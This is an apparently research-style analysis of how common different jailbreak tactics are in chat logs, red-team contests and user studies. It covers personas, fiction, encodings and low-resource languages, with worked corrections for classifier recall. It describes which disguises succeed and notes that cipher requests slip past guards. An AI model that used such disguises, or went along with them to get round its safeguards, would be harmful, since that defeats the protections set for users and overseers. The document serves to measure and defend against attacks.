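*WildTeaming at Scale* looked for jailbreak tactics of any kind in 16,854 prompts selected from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log of a million conversations. The researchers identified 35 tactics by reading about 200 prompts, then had GPT-4 look for these and any new ones in the rest. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters.

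These numbers measure the variety of tactics and are hard to convert into shares of prompts. The average prompt used 6.26 tactics, many of them minor, such as a content warning before the harmful part, a joke, or blaming the model for refusing. A persona prompt could contain all three. A tactic could appear in 10% of the prompts without being the main disguise in any of them.

### People asked to jailbreak a model

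*Guarding the Guardrails* describes a contest in which 48 master's students in Rome each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English chat model. The researchers labelled 1,364 conversations by hand, often with more than one label each. Of these sources, only this paper tries to count every family of disguise.

| Family | Conversations | Share | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | 696 | 51.0% | 15.1% |
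| Conflicting goals, such as an order to ignore the rules | 624 | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Distraction or overload | 289 | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| False or gradually escalating context | 198 | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Claimed privileges | 100 | 7.3% | 11.0% |
| Ready-made automatic triggers | 51 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

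The 51% for impersonation and fiction also counts requests with an innocent pretext, such as academic research. At most 291 conversations used such a pretext, so at least 405 of the 696 in this category used role-play or fiction. The share that used role-play or fiction is therefore between 30% and 51%, well below the 80% or more in the shared collections.

The encoding family also includes low-resource languages, paraphrases, and trigger phrases that don't disguise the request. Trigger phrases alone account for 41 conversations and 12 successes. If these are among the family's 139 conversations, only one of the other 98 succeeded. But the researchers may have counted them as automatic triggers, a category that also has 12 successes.

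Encoding had the lowest success rate of the seven families that use a technique. It succeeded in 13 of 139 conversations, compared with 7 of 110 for plain requests, a difference that could be due to chance. A 7-billion-parameter model may not have understood many of the encoded requests, as happened with the small chat models that Maddula tested. Students who noticed this would presumably have tried something else, so a contest against a stronger model might have produced more encoded attempts.

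Three of the nine tasks also involved no harmful request. In these, the students tried to make the model reveal a secret word, reveal its instructions, or break an arbitrary rule.

Yu and colleagues asked 92 people to get a fake news story out of GPT-3.5, with no limit on the number of attempts. Half of the participants rated themselves as novices at jailbreaking and half as experts. Among the novices, 39 of 46 tried the plain request, compared with 11 of 46 experts. All of these attempts failed. Most experts imitated prompts they already knew, usually with a persona or an innocent pretext. (The paper gives their number as 41, or 95.3%, but 41 of 46 is 89.1%.)

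Just over half of the participants tried a direct request at some point. Direct requests probably made up a smaller share of attempts, because people kept going after the direct request failed. Participants could write prompts in any form, but the researchers' list of strategies includes no ciphers or low-resource languages. Participants may have had little reason to try these with one fairly mild task and a single model.

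Professional attackers behave differently. For *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) hired experienced testers to attack chat models that had several kinds of safety training but no guard model in front. The testers labelled each of the 537 successful jailbreaks in the resulting dataset with one main tactic. More than 90% of the successes on HarmBench's requests took more than one message.

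The dataset leaves out failures, so a tactic that testers tried constantly without success would not appear in it. Its categories also don't match the four families. It groups fiction with urgent and emotional appeals under "request framing", and encodings with synonyms and requests buried in harmless text under "obfuscation". Obfuscation and direct requests were among the tactics that worked against all four defences the researchers tested on HarmBench, which is a reason to doubt that skilled attackers rely on personas as heavily as people who share prompts online do.

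### How the mix changes

During 2023, individual templates appeared and disappeared much faster than the families they belonged to. The original "Do Anything Now" group first appeared on Reddit in January and stopped spreading after October. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's repeated fixes may be the reason. Of the 55 prompts they tested on the version of ChatGPT released that November, 39 succeeded less than 10% of the time.

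Prompt writers responded with new versions. Liu and colleagues found that version 5.0 of "Do Anything Now" succeeded in 93 of 200 attempts and version 9.0 in all 200. In the WildChat logs, prompts with that name got a toxic reply 15.8% of the time, compared with 38% to 71% for the other six named prompts. The two newest large groups of prompts that Shen and colleagues found both appeared after May 2023, and one asks for answers as a narrative. Personas and fiction therefore seem to have stayed popular throughout the year, even as particular characters stopped working.

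Part of any apparent trend comes from where researchers collect prompts. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of jailbreak prompts each month, but from September, websites supplied more than 75%. A collection that covered only Reddit would have shown jailbreaks declining.

The mix of disguises also depends on the defence. The testers in the study by Li, Han and colleagues described switching tactics between models. One wrote that fiction is "usually a major go-to" but was far less effective against one defence, although a colleague found that it worked fairly well against the same defence. When a defence reacted to certain words, several testers used substitutes. A developer who installs a guard that reliably catches personas should therefore expect fewer personas in later logs and more of whatever the guard misses.

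### Correcting for what a filter misses

Researchers search logs with classifiers because a million conversations are too many to read. Their counts are therefore too low for the kinds of attempts that classifiers miss.

*WildTeaming at Scale* put prompts through several filters. OpenAI's moderation service had to flag either the prompt or the reply. The paper then tested the prompt on Tulu 2 7B, a model with light safety training, and kept it only if Llama Guard judged the answer harmful. Including flagged replies helps to find encoded requests, since the original chat model may have answered in plain text. But Tulu then has to understand the same cipher, and a 7-billion-parameter model usually won't. The second filter also removes direct requests that Tulu refuses, by design, so the selected prompts can't show how common direct requests are either.

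WildChat gives a rough idea of how much a single classifier misses. Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, flagged 8.12% of user messages, the moderation service flagged 6.05%, and both flagged 3.73%. When Zhao, Ren and colleagues checked messages that only one of them had flagged, most were really toxic. If there were no false flags and the two classifiers' misses were unrelated, the moderation service's recall would be 3.73/8.12, or 46%, and Detoxify's would be 62%. The true share of toxic messages would be

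$$\frac{8.12 \times 6.05}{3.73} \approx 13.2\%,$$

compared with the 10.46% that at least one of them flagged. In reality, the misses are almost certainly related, because neither classifier is likely to flag a cipher. Encoded requests would be missing from all of these figures, including the corrected one.

A researcher who knows the classifier's recall on each disguise can correct the shares directly. Let $o_d$ be the share of flagged attempts that use disguise $d$, and let $r_d$ be the recall on that disguise. If the classifier never flags a harmless prompt, the true share $t_d$ is proportional to $o_d/r_d$. Dividing by the total makes the shares add up to 100%:

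$$t_d = \frac{o_d/r_d}{\sum_k o_k/r_k}.$$

In an invented example, 69% of the attempts a classifier flags in a log are direct requests, 30% use a persona or fiction, and 1% are encoded.

| Type of attempt | Share of flagged attempts | Recall | Actual attempts per 100 flagged | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 69% | 0.90 | 76.7 | 51% |
| Persona or fiction | 30% | 0.55 | 54.5 | 36% |
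| Encoded | 1% | 0.05 | 20.0 | 13% |

For every 100 attempts that the classifier flagged, there were about 151 in total. Each flagged direct request represents 1.1 attempts, but each flagged encoded request represents 20. Any error in the encoded count or its recall therefore has a large effect:

| Recall on encoded attempts | Direct | Persona or fiction | Encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 54% | 39% | 7% |
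| 0.05 | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| 0.02 | 42% | 30% | 28% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 24% | 43% |

The lower recalls are realistic, since both guards that Zhang and colleagues tested missed almost every request in cipher. A test of 100 prompts can't reliably tell a recall of 1% from 2%, yet that difference changes the corrected share from 43% to 28%. If recall is zero, the formula fails because there are no flagged attempts to scale up.

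Chance and false positives add further uncertainty. Suppose the 1% in the example is 10 prompts out of 1,000. A count of 10 is compatible with an expected count of about 5 to 18, so the corrected share could be between 7% and 22% even if the recall of 0.05 is exactly right. If five of the ten were harmless strings, the corrected share would fall from 13% to 7%.

The estimate for personas and fiction is much less sensitive to recall. If recall were 0.40 instead of 0.55, their share would rise from 36% to 44%, and if it were 0.85, their share would fall to 27%. Recall on collected jailbreaks differs greatly between guards, so a researcher should still measure it for the classifier used to search the log.

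Reading a random sample of unflagged prompts would avoid the circularity, but the sample would have to be large to catch rare disguises. If 1 in 10,000 unflagged prompts were an encoded attempt, a reviewer would have to read about 10,000 to expect to find one. Reviewers could read far fewer by searching for text that looks encoded, whether or not it seems harmful, then decoding it and judging the contents. This would still miss encodings that nobody thought to look for.

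### Plausible ranges

The ranges below are judgements based on these sources, not calculations. The range for direct requests is a share of all attempts, but the others are shares of disguised attempts only, because the evidence on how many attempts are disguised is weak. The ranges for the disguises can add up to more than 100% because one prompt can use several.

| Family | Plausible share | Confidence |
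|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 30–80% of all attempts | Low |
| Persona framing | 25–80% of disguised attempts | Moderate that it is the most common of the four disguises, low for the figure |
| Nested fiction | 5–30% of disguised attempts | Low |
| Encoding | 1–15% of disguised attempts | Low |
| Low-resource language | Under 5% of disguised attempts | Very low |

Direct requests made up only 8% of attempts in the contest, but its participants had instructions to jailbreak the model and two hours to do it. Ordinary users probably start with a direct request far more often, as the novices in the user study did, and many may give up after a refusal.

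The low end of the range for persona framing comes from the contest, where role-play appeared in combination with other techniques in 331 conversations, about 26% of those that used any technique. The high end is a little below the figures from the shared collections, which probably overstate personas. Nested fiction has no separate count. Yu and colleagues grouped imagined scenarios with characters, and that category made up 31% of their prompts, so fiction alone was probably less common.

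Low-resource languages are the hardest disguise to count, because a log records the language of a message but not why the user chose it. WildChat includes 68 languages with more than 100 prompts each, and most people who wrote in them were presumably using a language they speak. One of the 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat relied on translation, which is the closest thing to a count of deliberate use, but it may not have involved a low-resource language.

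The upper limit for encoding is somewhat above the contest's figure of 11% of conversations that used a technique. The limit is higher because the contest's model was too weak to reward ciphers, even though its encoding category was too broad. The range may already be too low for current systems, because the WildChat logs end in May 2024 and attackers have more reason to use ciphers as chat models get better at reading them.
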